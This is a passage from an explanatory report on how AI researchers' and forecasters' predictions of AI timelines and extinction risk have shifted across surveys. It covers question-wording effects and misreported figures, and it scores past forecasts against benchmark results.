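| 2019, new sample, Zhang and colleagues | 289 | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median paid worker | 2060 |
| 2019, people from the 2016 survey, Zhang and colleagues | 49 | HLMI | 2076 (2062 when first asked) |
| 2022, Grace and colleagues | 738 | HLMI | 2060 |
| 2023, Grace and colleagues | 2,778 | HLMI | 2047 |

Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for HLMI moved one year earlier. Someone who assumed the same chance of success every year would have moved it six years later, so researchers had in effect become a little more bullish. The shift was small given that GPT-3, the language model that first showed how far scale alone could take the technology, came out in 2020.

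Over the next fourteen months the forecast date for HLMI moved thirteen years closer, from 2060 to 2047. The date for full automation of labour (FAOL) moved 48 years closer, from 2164 to 2116. Grace and colleagues tested the FAOL change among respondents who received one of the two forms of the question, and found that chance would very rarely produce so large a shift (p = 0.005). The form of the question doesn't explain the change in HLMI either. Half the respondents in each survey receive a form that yields later dates, and in 2023 even they put HLMI 34 years away, sooner than the 37 years that remained under the combined 2022 forecast.

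During those months, OpenAI released ChatGPT (November 2022) and GPT-4 (March 2023). Google launched Bard, Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, and Anthropic released the first two versions of Claude. Many well-known researchers signed two public letters about the dangers of AI, and governments in the United States, Britain and the European Union began to discuss regulation.

Counted from 2023, the wait fell by about a third in each of three forecasts. The wait for HLMI fell from 37 years to 24, and the wait for FAOL fell from 141 years to 93. The year by which researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance moved from 2029 to 2027, which cut that wait from six years to four.

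Forecasts for particular tasks changed much less. Grace and colleagues asked about 32 of the same tasks in both years, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. On average the 50% date moved only one year closer, and for 11 of the 32 it moved further away. If researchers had decided that everything would arrive a third sooner, a task they had expected in nine years would have moved three years closer. The answers fit two possible explanations. ChatGPT and GPT-4 showed a single system handling many kinds of work, which may have affected forecasts for "every task" more than forecasts for laundry. Or researchers may have so little evidence for a date decades away that a change of mood can move it a long way.

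AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose full title sums them up as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". At least one forecast seems to have moved later. In 2023, researchers expected AI to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 27 years, or by about 2050. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives the median in the 2024 survey as about 2054. Todd adds that AI seems to have solved one of those problems in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. The 2024 answers predate nearly all the recent progress in AI agents, so they cannot show how researchers reacted to it.

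### Going back to the same people

The AI Impacts surveys draw a new sample each time. In 2019, about three and a third years after the 2016 survey, Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 of its respondents. As far as they knew, they were the first in this field to survey the same people again. Eighty-four replied, but only 49 gave usable answers that Zhang and colleagues could match to earlier ones.

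The group's date for HLMI moved fourteen years later, from 2062 to 2076. If the researchers assumed a constant yearly chance of HLMI, the passage of time alone would explain only about three of those years, and the rest would mean that they had grown more doubtful. But when Zhang and colleagues compared the change with what randomly shuffling the answers would produce, it was not significant at the usual 5% level.

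Zhang and colleagues also surveyed a new sample that year. They wrote to 2,652 authors from two leading conferences and used 289 of the replies in their forecast of human-level machine intelligence. The new sample's date was 2060, close to the 2058 that Zhang and colleagues calculated for the 2016 respondents, and they described opinion as stable. The answers from the 49 suggest otherwise. The average could have stayed about the same because newcomers expected AI sooner than the people they joined, or because the new sample was given the easier target described earlier. The data can't separate the two explanations.

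The people who answered again were also not quite typical of the original group. Only 14% had taken their first degree in Asia, against 29% of those who did not reply. In the new sample, researchers educated in Asia predicted waits about half as long as researchers educated in North America did, so the panel had too few of the people who tend to expect AI soonest. This cannot create a false change, because each person's new answer is compared with their own earlier one, but the 49 may not represent all 352.

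Forecasts of nearer events, by contrast, moved earlier. In 2016, researchers gave AI an even chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059, while the 2019 respondents gave it an even chance by 2034. The 2019 respondents also expected AI to assemble any LEGO set and compose a Top 40 song sooner than the 2016 respondents had. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the bestseller forecast changed because of advances in language processing with transformers, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots. A response to evidence should look like this, since the forecast closest to the new results moved by 25 years while the forecast for human-level AI stayed the same. However, most of these answers came from new respondents, and Zhang and colleagues could match only 41 people to their earlier answers about milestones.

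Between 2016 and 2019, researchers' forecasts for the nearer milestones changed, but their forecasts for human-level AI did not get earlier. Between 2022 and 2023, their forecasts for HLMI became much earlier, while those for individual tasks hardly changed. Researchers seem not to derive their date for HLMI from their dates for the steps toward it.

### Stated risk

Researchers' estimates of the danger have changed far less than their timelines. In every AI Impacts survey up to 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or something similar was at least 5%. The 2023 survey used four versions of the question, and the median answer was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. Depending on the version, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. About two thirds of respondents thought good outcomes of superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but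 nearly half of those optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

Researchers can reasonably move their forecast for HLMI thirteen years earlier without changing their estimate of its risk. If a researcher thinks HLMI carries a 5% chance of catastrophe whenever it arrives, moving its expected arrival from 2060 to 2047 doesn't change that estimate. The estimate should rise only if the researcher also thinks the lost years would have helped make AI safe.

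The median can stay the same even when some researchers change their estimates, though. AI Impacts calculated what would happen if the least worried people had dropped out of the survey or skipped a question. The true median would then be at the 45th percentile of the answers, which is still 5%. People near the middle of the range had evidently all picked the same round number, so some of them could double or halve their estimates without changing the median.

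Zhang and colleagues got a lower figure in 2019, when the median respondent gave an extremely bad outcome a 2% chance. But they judged their respondents' views of AI's impact to be consistent with those of 2016, and the difference between 2% and 5% is weak evidence that researchers became calmer after 2016 and more worried again by 2022.

### Who answers

About 15% of the researchers invited in 2023 took part. Half of those gave extinction or a similar disaster at least a 5% chance, which is 7% to 8% of everyone invited. The views of the other 85% have to be inferred.

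Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), was among about 20,000 people invited to take the survey, but he declined after reading the questions. In *Scientific American*'s "AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks", he objected that many of the questions took the viewpoint of people who already believed AI was an existential threat, and that this framing promoted the idea.

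AI Impacts had tried to prevent this. It left the topic out of the invitation, paid respondents, and asked half of them about everyday harms such as misinformation before mentioning extinction. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. That figure excludes anyone who looked through the questions and answered none, so it probably misses people like Dietterich. Grace and colleagues also looked up the backgrounds of many non-respondents to see whether some groups had answered less than others. That check can detect a shortage of professors or Europeans but not a shortage of sceptics within each group.

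A University College London team also surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam summarized the result as "Our survey suggests not". AI Impacts points out that only 4% of those invited replied and that the team appears to have excluded a fifth of the completed answers. Those are real weaknesses, but the two surveys' findings may be compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% when asked for a number and still worry more about other things.

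It also matters which researchers are invited and which reply. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and from universities. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. In the 2019 survey, academics were more likely than others to reply. If academics are also more sceptical about timelines, the published dates are probably somewhat late. Sarma and colleagues raise the opposite worry, that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

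These biases affect a comparison between years less than they affect any single result. If sceptics were equally likely to skip the 2022 and 2023 surveys, both forecast dates are too early, but the thirteen-year difference between them still holds. The difference would be misleading only if the mix of respondents had changed. That could have happened after ChatGPT, when AI risk became front-page news, but an invitation that didn't reveal the topic would have limited the change.

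### Surveys with nothing to compare them to

Researchers may well have changed their opinions on the topics of two recent results, but neither result can show a change. In March 2025 an AAAI panel published a survey of 475 people, mostly academics. About three quarters thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current methods would produce AGI. The question didn't ask when AGI would arrive, so a researcher could agree with the majority and still expect AGI by 2040 through some other method.

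*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. Sandle took this as a sign that unease had spread well beyond safety campaigners, and it may have. In 2023, Grace and colleagues had found researchers divided over whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. But the two results don't show how far opinion moved, because a researcher can think slower progress would be better without wanting developers to slow down or stop.

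### What a fresh sample can show

A survey that asks a new sample the same question each time is a *repeated cross-section*. It can show that a population's answers have changed, but not which individuals changed. The thirteen-year move could mean that nearly everyone shifted somewhat, that a minority shifted a lot, or that newcomers with earlier dates replaced people with later ones.

Turnover among researchers is a poor explanation for the change in forecasts from 2022 to 2023. If a fifth of the researchers were new to the field and the rest still said 2060, the newcomers would have had to name 1995 for a plain average to reach 2047. Even if two fifths were new, they would have had to expect HLMI by about 2028. That much turnover in fourteen months is hard to believe, and the four venues that Grace and colleagues added in 2023 made no notable difference. Many of the researchers who answered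 in 2022 must have changed their minds by the autumn of 2023.

The argument fails over longer periods. In 2023 the median respondent had spent five years in the area of AI they had worked in longest, so perhaps half had entered the field since the 2016 survey. New arrivals could explain much of the fourteen-year shift in the forecast, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey.

The surveys give only hints about why researchers changed their predictions. Most respondents in 2023 said that their area had progressed faster in the second half of their time in it than in the first, which suggests that they were reacting to their own work. Grace and colleagues also asked 671 respondents how far they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. About 46% said a moderate amount and 10% said a lot, so more than half did not think they were repeating the common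 view. But people are poor judges of how much their colleagues influence them, and nobody asked these researchers what had changed their minds. Other possible influences in the same months were their first use of ChatGPT, public warnings from eminent colleagues and the start of daily news coverage of AI.

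## Experiments on how the wording of a question changes the answer

The 2022 and 2023 surveys can be compared because their wording stayed the same. Within each survey, though, the organisers randomly assigned respondents to groups that received different wordings of nearly the same question. Because the assignment was random, a large difference between the groups' answers must come from the wording.

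### Years or probabilities

Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. They asked the other half how likely HLMI was to be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. In principle the two forms are interchangeable, since a person who thinks there is a 50% chance of HLMI within 20 years should answer "20 years" on the first and "50%" on the second.

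In 2023, respondents asked for years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. Both figures come from fitted curves, but the raw answers, which Adamczewski (2024) reports in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, show the same doubling. The median respondent asked for years gave HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years and a 50% chance within 20, compared with 10 and 40 years for the median respondent asked for probabilities.

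Other questions produced the same pattern. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would have an even chance of being able to replace retail salespeople, about 85% of respondents named a date within 20 years. When they asked how likely this was within 20 years, half the respondents said 50% or less.

The two forms may produce different answers because each suggests a scale. Someone with no firm opinion who sees 10, 20 and 40 years may take 40 years as a normal length of time to wait, and spread their probabilities accordingly. Neither form is known to be more accurate than the other. Wording probably affects answers outside surveys too. A scientist who tells one interviewer that human-level AI is 20 years away, and later tells another that it has a 30% chance of arriving within 20 years, appears to have become more doubtful, but two random halves of one survey gave those same median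 answers in the same month.

### Tasks or occupations

The other experiment produced a much larger gap. Some respondents answered a question about HLMI, which covers every task, and others answered one about full automation of labour (FAOL), which covers every occupation.

| Survey | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
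| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task a surgeon does, including reassuring the patient and deciding when not to operate, can do the surgeon's job. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) also covers unpaid tasks, so if anything it should arrive later than full automation of labor (FAOL), but the respondents predicted it would arrive about seventy years earlier.

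Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers differ, but they point to two differences in the questionnaire. Only the HLMI question came with an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And before respondents estimated when FAOL would arrive, they had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then think of an occupation that would be among the last. That exercise seems likely to matter a good deal, because a person who has just pictured the hardest job to automate, perhaps a judge or a priest, will base their estimate for "all occupations" on that job, while a person who reads "every task" may picture the tasks of their own working day.

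### Why this does not explain the thirteen-year shift

Wording probably doesn't explain the thirteen-year shift in the HLMI forecast between 2022 and 2023, even though both gaps are larger than that shift. The questions stayed the same, so any bias a form introduced in one year should have appeared in the next as well, leaving the difference between the two years unaffected.

Grace and colleagues also compared answers to a single wording of the question, which gave respondents fixed probabilities and asked for years. The predicted wait for HLMI was shorter in 2023 than in 2022 by more than chance would explain (p = 0.0001). The predicted wait fell by about a third under both definitions.

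The size of the shift in years does depend on the form of the question. If everyone predicts a wait twice as long on one form as on the other, the same change of opinion would appear as a drop from 40 years to 30 on the first and from 20 to 15 on the second. It is therefore safer to describe the shift as "about a third sooner" than as "thirteen years sooner".

Two forms of a question can show opposite trends. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved one year earlier and the FAOL date moved 28 years later. Anyone following only the FAOL question, about occupations, would have concluded that researchers were losing confidence in AI during the years when GPT-3 was developed. Some of that movement may be noise, but the opposite trends are a reason to trust the 2022–23 shift, when both dates moved in the same direction, more than any trend over the previous six years.

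Reporting a forecast as a date or as the number of years remaining can change how large a revision appears. When AI Impacts announced its preliminary results in *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), it gave the HLMI date as 2059, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey, and described the timeline as about eight years shorter. The predicted date was only two years earlier, and the other six years had passed between the surveys. AI Impacts also acknowledged in the announcement that leaving the FAOL answers out of the headline was a bias.

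### A median of 2073 from the same answers

Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers and obtained a median of 2073, 26 years later than the published date for HLMI, because he combined the same answers differently.

The largest was to treat HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and pool the replies, giving each wording equal weight. He expected readers to remember a single number whatever the survey's organisers did, and to choose the one that suited them. Of the first twenty articles he found citing the survey, six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both dates, and the rest gave neither. The public therefore mostly knows the earlier of the two forecasts, though Grace and colleagues gave them equal prominence.

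He also combined the individual forecasts by taking the median probability for each year instead of the mean. Suppose five researchers put the chance of full automation by 2050 at 0%, 5%, 10%, 90% and 95%. The mean is 40%, because two confident people pull it up, while the median is 10%. For a much later year, the same five might say 0%, 70%, 95%, 100% and 100%. The mean is then 73%, because one sceptic pulls it down, and the median is 95%. Taking medians therefore lowers the pooled probability for early years and raises it for late ones, which makes the group look more certain about when automation will happen. With the published method, the FAOL forecast reaches 80% only in 2843. Adamczewski's pooled forecast reaches 20% in 2048 and 80% in 2103.

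A third change corrected a flaw but barely affected the combined result. The published analysis fits each person's three answers with a type of curve that can pass exactly through only two points. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. Adamczewski instead used curves that pass through all three points.

Adamczewski had moderate confidence that pooling the two questions was an improvement, and very low confidence in using the median, which he chose mainly for convenience. So 2073 is not a better estimate of when AI will do all human work. Averaging two contradictory answers also does not reveal what people would say if they noticed the contradiction. Adamczewski concedes that a purist might call expert opinion on this question undefined. His more useful recommendation is to show the spread of answers, which a single median year hides.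 For automation by 2048, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60%.

### Percentages or odds

Questions about extinction are even more sensitive to wording, at least when ordinary people answer them. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which participants estimated and debated catastrophic risks. Alongside it, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The tournament's AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI at 3%, while its superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments, put it at 0.38%.

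The institute then asked the same people again in a different format. It showed them about ten known probabilities, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning and a 1-in-10-million chance that a newborn will become US president, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, which are 750,000 and 600,000 times smaller than the first medians.

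Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discussed the result in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He suspects that many people do not distinguish between 2% and one in 300,000 when they mean "unlikely". As an example, he recalled that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist about AI causing extinction and put the chance at about 15%.

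The examples may have pushed people too far the other way, though. When the institute removed the rarest examples in a follow-up, several respondents chose the lowest number still on the list. They seem to have meant that extinction was less likely than anything they had been shown, so their answers depended on the list. The institute also changed the format and the examples at the same time, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

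Nobody had tried this on experts or superforecasters when Karger spoke. An employee of the institute, replying to readers of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, said the size of the effect had surprised the team, but expected it to be smaller among people who already had considered views or were used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but an effect of 750,000 times could shrink a great deal and still matter. Until someone runs the test, a median of 5% among AI researchers shows that many of them think the danger is real, but much less about whether they would put the risk at one in 20 or one in 2,000.

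Rewording a question while still asking for a percentage changed researchers' answers only modestly. In the 2023 survey, 47% of those asked whether AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment gave it at least a 10% chance. Among those asked about the same outcome arising because humans could not control AI, 51% did. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. The four-point difference could be due to chance, but answers to the narrower question should have been clearly lower.

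Comparing a person's P(doom) estimates over time therefore requires checking that the questions asked for the same answer format as well as about the same event. A move from "a few per cent" to "one in a thousand" may reflect a real change of view or just an interviewer asking for odds.

### Two changes that were mistakes in reporting

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly collects AI forecasts from several hundred specialists. In its first report, published that November, the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outperforms any human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer.

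The panellists had answered a different question. The institute had described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios and asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each one as the best match for what had happened. This percentage need not equal the probability of the scenario. For example, a forecaster might think that rapid progress has a 20% chance, that 90% of panellists would choose "rapid" if it happened, and that 10% would choose it even if it didn't. That forecaster should expect a share of 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%, or 26%. Under the same assumptions about how panellists would choose, a forecast share of 23% implies a belief of only about 16%.

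The institute had a sensible reason for asking this way. It can count a vote in 2030 and score the forecasts, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was rapid. But at least one panellist later said he had misread the question, and others probably did too, so the panel's beliefs can't be recovered from its answers. Readers pointed out the problem, and within weeks the institute had reworded its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. In December the technology blogger Wladawsky-Berger (2025) was still telling readers that experts saw only a 23% chance. If a later survey asks directly how likely the rapid scenario is and gets 16%, people who remember the first headline will think experts have become more doubtful.

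The second case is the coverage of *AI 2027* in early 2026. The *Guardian* ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* ran similar stories. As described earlier, the reporters compared the scenario's modal year with later dates of another kind. The AI Futures Project's correction shows that the confusion went beyond this comparison.

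Most of the articles took their new date from the group's forecasting model, which displayed the arrival date calculated with every input at its median. That date is neither the mode nor the median of the model's forecast. Suppose a milestone requires engineers to overcome two independent obstacles, which they work on at the same time, and each will take 2, 4 or 10 years with equal probability. With both inputs at their medians, the model gives four years. But the chance that both obstacles fall within four years is 2/3 × 2/3, or 44%, so the true median is ten years.

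The model's website was also using Eli Lifland's inputs, but the articles attributed the output to Daniel Kokotajlo, whose median dates have been several years earlier than Lifland's. The apparent delay therefore mixed up two people's forecasts and two different statistics. Kokotajlo did move his median later, by about two and a half years. The AI Futures Project accepted some of the blame for not making its old medians or new modal year more prominent, and has since changed the site to show Kokotajlo's inputs.

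### When the meaning of AGI moves

Survey organisers control how their questions are worded, but in public debate each speaker chooses their own wording. The same speaker may use "AGI" to mean one thing in 2020 and another in 2026 without saying so.

The AI Futures Project's unusually detailed record of Kokotajlo's forecasts contains an example. It lists his median for AGI as 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 that November, but the two dates come from statements about different events. The first is inferred from his giving HLMI a 40% chance by 2040. The second comes from his remark that a "point of no return" had about a 50% chance of happening by 2030. Such a point could come some time before machines can do everything. GPT-3 appeared between the two statements, so much of the twenty-year drop may reflect a real change in his view, but it is unclear from the record how much.

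An unchanged date can also hide a change in expectations. A researcher might have said in 2020 that AGI would arrive in 2040, meaning a machine that could converse fluently and pass university exams. In 2026 the researcher might still say 2040, but mean a machine that can run a company for a year without help. The best check is to ask for a date under the old definition. If the researcher answers that such a machine already exists, their forecast under that definition has moved earlier by well over a decade.

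When nobody can ask that question, forecasts for specific abilities are the next best evidence. Someone who now thinks machines are improving faster should also expect them to write software or run a laboratory sooner, while someone who has only redefined AGI has no reason to change those dates. By this standard the 2022–23 survey shift is a little suspect, since the dates for particular tasks hardly moved. The wording of the question had not changed, but after ChatGPT respondents may have thought of a different set of tasks when they read "every task".

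Redefinition is not always an evasion. Someone who thought that only a generally intelligent machine could win at chess had good reason to stop using chess as the test after Deep Blue won. That person learned that chess was a poor test, but learned nothing about how soon general intelligence will come.

Questions tied to a measurement avoid most of this problem. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel estimated when a model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, as measured by METR. The median expert gave a 50% chance that this would happen by 2030. If an expert later names a different year, they will have changed their mind about AI progress, provided that METR has not changed its tasks.

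## Forecasts checked against what happened

Since 2021, several groups have collected AI forecasts that name a measurable outcome and a date, so that they can be checked later. The forecasts came from professional forecasters, AI researchers and the public. Most of them underestimated how well AI would do on tests of ability. Their errors on revenue, jobs and public opinion were less consistent, and a few forecasts were too high.

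### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, opened a forecasting contest on four *benchmarks*, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI models. They included MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best score any system would reach by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025, with a prize pool of $5,000 per question. The forecasters assigned probabilities to a range of scores, so Steinhardt could check how unlikely they had considered the actual result.

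The best system in 2021 scored 6.9% on the MATH benchmark. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and a little over 50% by June 2025, and Steinhardt thought the 2025 figure was surprisingly high. On 30 June 2022, the day the first forecasts fell due, Google published a model that scored 50.3%. On MMLU the forecasters expected 57.1%, and the best system scored about 68%. Steinhardt (2022) showed in *AI forecasting one year in* that both results lay in the far tail of the forecasters' probability distributions. If Google had published a day later, the 2022 forecast for MATH would have looked much better, but the score expected for 2025 would still have arrived about three years early.

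Steinhardt considered whether he had simply hired poor forecasters. Hypermind's software limited how wide a range they could enter. But he had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a good record and a particular interest in AI, about $2,500 for a separate forecast without that limit, and the 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026. He suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse, since at least one had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond any model.

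In July 2022 he changed his own practice and published numerical forecasts for June 2023, together with his reasoning. The best MATH score that June was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, so he had given a 41% chance to a lower score. The MMLU result was at his 66th percentile. His reasoning also held up fairly well, although he had forgotten that larger models usually train on more data too. Hypermind's forecasters missed MMLU badly for a second year, even though Steinhardt had publicly warned that combining two existing methods would probably beat their median forecast.

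The second round also changed Steinhardt's opinion of experts. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he ranked the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus about level with himself, followed by AI experts, then superforecasters, then Hypermind. A year earlier he had thought experts were the worst of all, but he had based that on hallway conversations, and he now had formal predictions from people with a small financial reason to be right. He concluded that experts could forecast well with some practice and the right incentives. The experts who volunteer to forecast may be better at it than their colleagues, as he acknowledged, so the ranking is weak evidence about the typical researcher.

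### A gold medal by 2025

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and subject specialists answered the same questions. The tournament had 169 participants and 172 questions, 38 of which had been resolved by the summer of 2025. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute compared the probabilities each group had given to four AI results that occurred.

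| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. In late 2021 two AI safety researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, were debating whether AI would advance in sudden jumps, as Yudkowsky expected, or more smoothly. To make their disagreement testable, each gave a probability that an AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. Christiano said 8%, and Yudkowsky said at least 16%. People call this a bet, though the two men mainly staked their credibility.

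In July 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks prominent claims about AI, lists the forecast of an AI gold medal as the only success among its five settled predictions. The systems that reached gold that year all failed on problem 6, usually the hardest. At the 2026 Olympiad in Shanghai, several systems earned a perfect score.

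Yudkowsky won the bet, but the result settled little about their larger disagreement. He had given gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so someone who had trusted the two men equally should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one. If no AI had won gold, that person's confidence in Christiano should have risen only from 50% to 52%. Both men had thought gold unlikely, and Christiano's 8% was almost the same as the tournament experts' 8.6%.

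On average, superforecasters had given the four results a probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. Any forecaster will eventually see a 2.3% event happen, but four surprises in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance. They don't count as four separate mistakes, though, because the same rapid improvement in language models lay behind all of them.

Experts were more accurate than superforecasters on AI but not on the other subjects, and the two groups were about equally accurate over the 38 settled questions. Experts expected plants that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 600,000 tonnes in 2024, and superforecasters expected 320,000, but the plants captured 10,000. Specialists in both fields expected faster progress than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Some of the AI experts'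 advantage may therefore come from the enthusiasm people usually have for their own subject.

Two formulas, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend, did at least as well as the individual forecasters. The median of all participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not beat the trend formula. The institute had also hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose warnings about extinction to trust, but the most and least accurate participants held similar views about long-term risk.

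AI may be unusually hard to forecast. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay for the magazine *Asterisk*, Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 settled yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat a simple statistical rule on both groups, but by a smaller margin on AI. But these AI questions may just have been harder.

### The survey milestones

In 2023 Alexander mainly examined the 2016 AI Impacts survey, in which 352 researchers had predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a high-school essay. By his count, which took some judgement about when AI had first reached a milestone, the researchers were too early on six milestones and too late on six. They correctly expected AI to write a passable history essay in 2023. Only one milestone fell outside their 90% ranges, because no AI had yet beaten the best human players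 of the video game Angry Birds.

The 2022 survey, which repeated the questions with mostly new respondents, did far worse. Nine milestones had occurred by the time Alexander checked, all earlier than the respondents had forecast, and eight fell outside the 90% ranges. Some had occurred before the survey began. An AI had beaten professional poker players in 2019, but the respondents forecast this for 2027. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed, and Alexander's judges ruled that it met five milestones that the respondents had expected to take between four and ten years.

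Alexander argues that people with no firm view choose a wait that sounds right for a hard but possible task, and give the same wait whenever they are asked. For an event that came in 2023, a forecast of "six years" would look wise if made in 2016 and foolish if made in 2022. Between the two surveys, a forecaster with fixed dates would not have moved them, and one with a fixed wait would have moved them six years later. The median milestone moved three years later, halfway between the two, so the accuracy of the 2016 survey was partly luck.

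The researchers seem to have learned little from these mistakes. Even after ChatGPT had met five of the milestones years earlier than predicted, the 2023 survey's dates for the same tasks were only one year closer on average.

Mathematics was the exception, though the researchers still moved their forecasts too little. In 2016 they expected machines to prove theorems good enough for leading journals in 2066. The 2022 respondents expected this in 2037, 29 years earlier. AI systems were doing it by the summer of 2026. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), the forecaster Ajeya Cotra scored her own predictions for the year and listed more than a dozen open questions that AI agents had answered. Formal proof-checking software confirmed the results.

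### A better year

Forecasters did much better in the survey for 2025. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). Most had heard of the survey through social media or an AI newsletter. About three quarters had professional or academic experience in the field, usually five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the results.

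| Benchmark | Best score when forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is an expert's solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

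The median forecast was almost exactly right on two of the five tests and somewhat too high on software bugs. It was furthest off on hacking. Several respondents who explained their forecasts had not extended the existing trend, and others thought companies would avoid publishing scores that might alarm regulators.

The FrontierMath result is less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored about 24%, in December 2024 while the survey was still open. That score was already higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. People who answered afterwards forecast much higher scores. They were right to do so, and the timing shows they were responding to evidence, but the combined median is accurate partly because it includes their answers.

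Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher scores than the rest, but they were no more accurate overall. Epoch AI found that people with longer timelines did slightly better, though the difference could easily be due to chance. A person can expect fast progress on tests and still think human-level AI is decades off because they don't think the tests measure what matters, and one year of benchmark results can't settle whether they do.

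### The expert panel and the Millennium problems

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can detect changes in individuals' views. Its second wave ran from 18 August to 15 September 2025, and LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. One question was about the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. That is about 6% a year over fifteen years, if the chance is the same each year.

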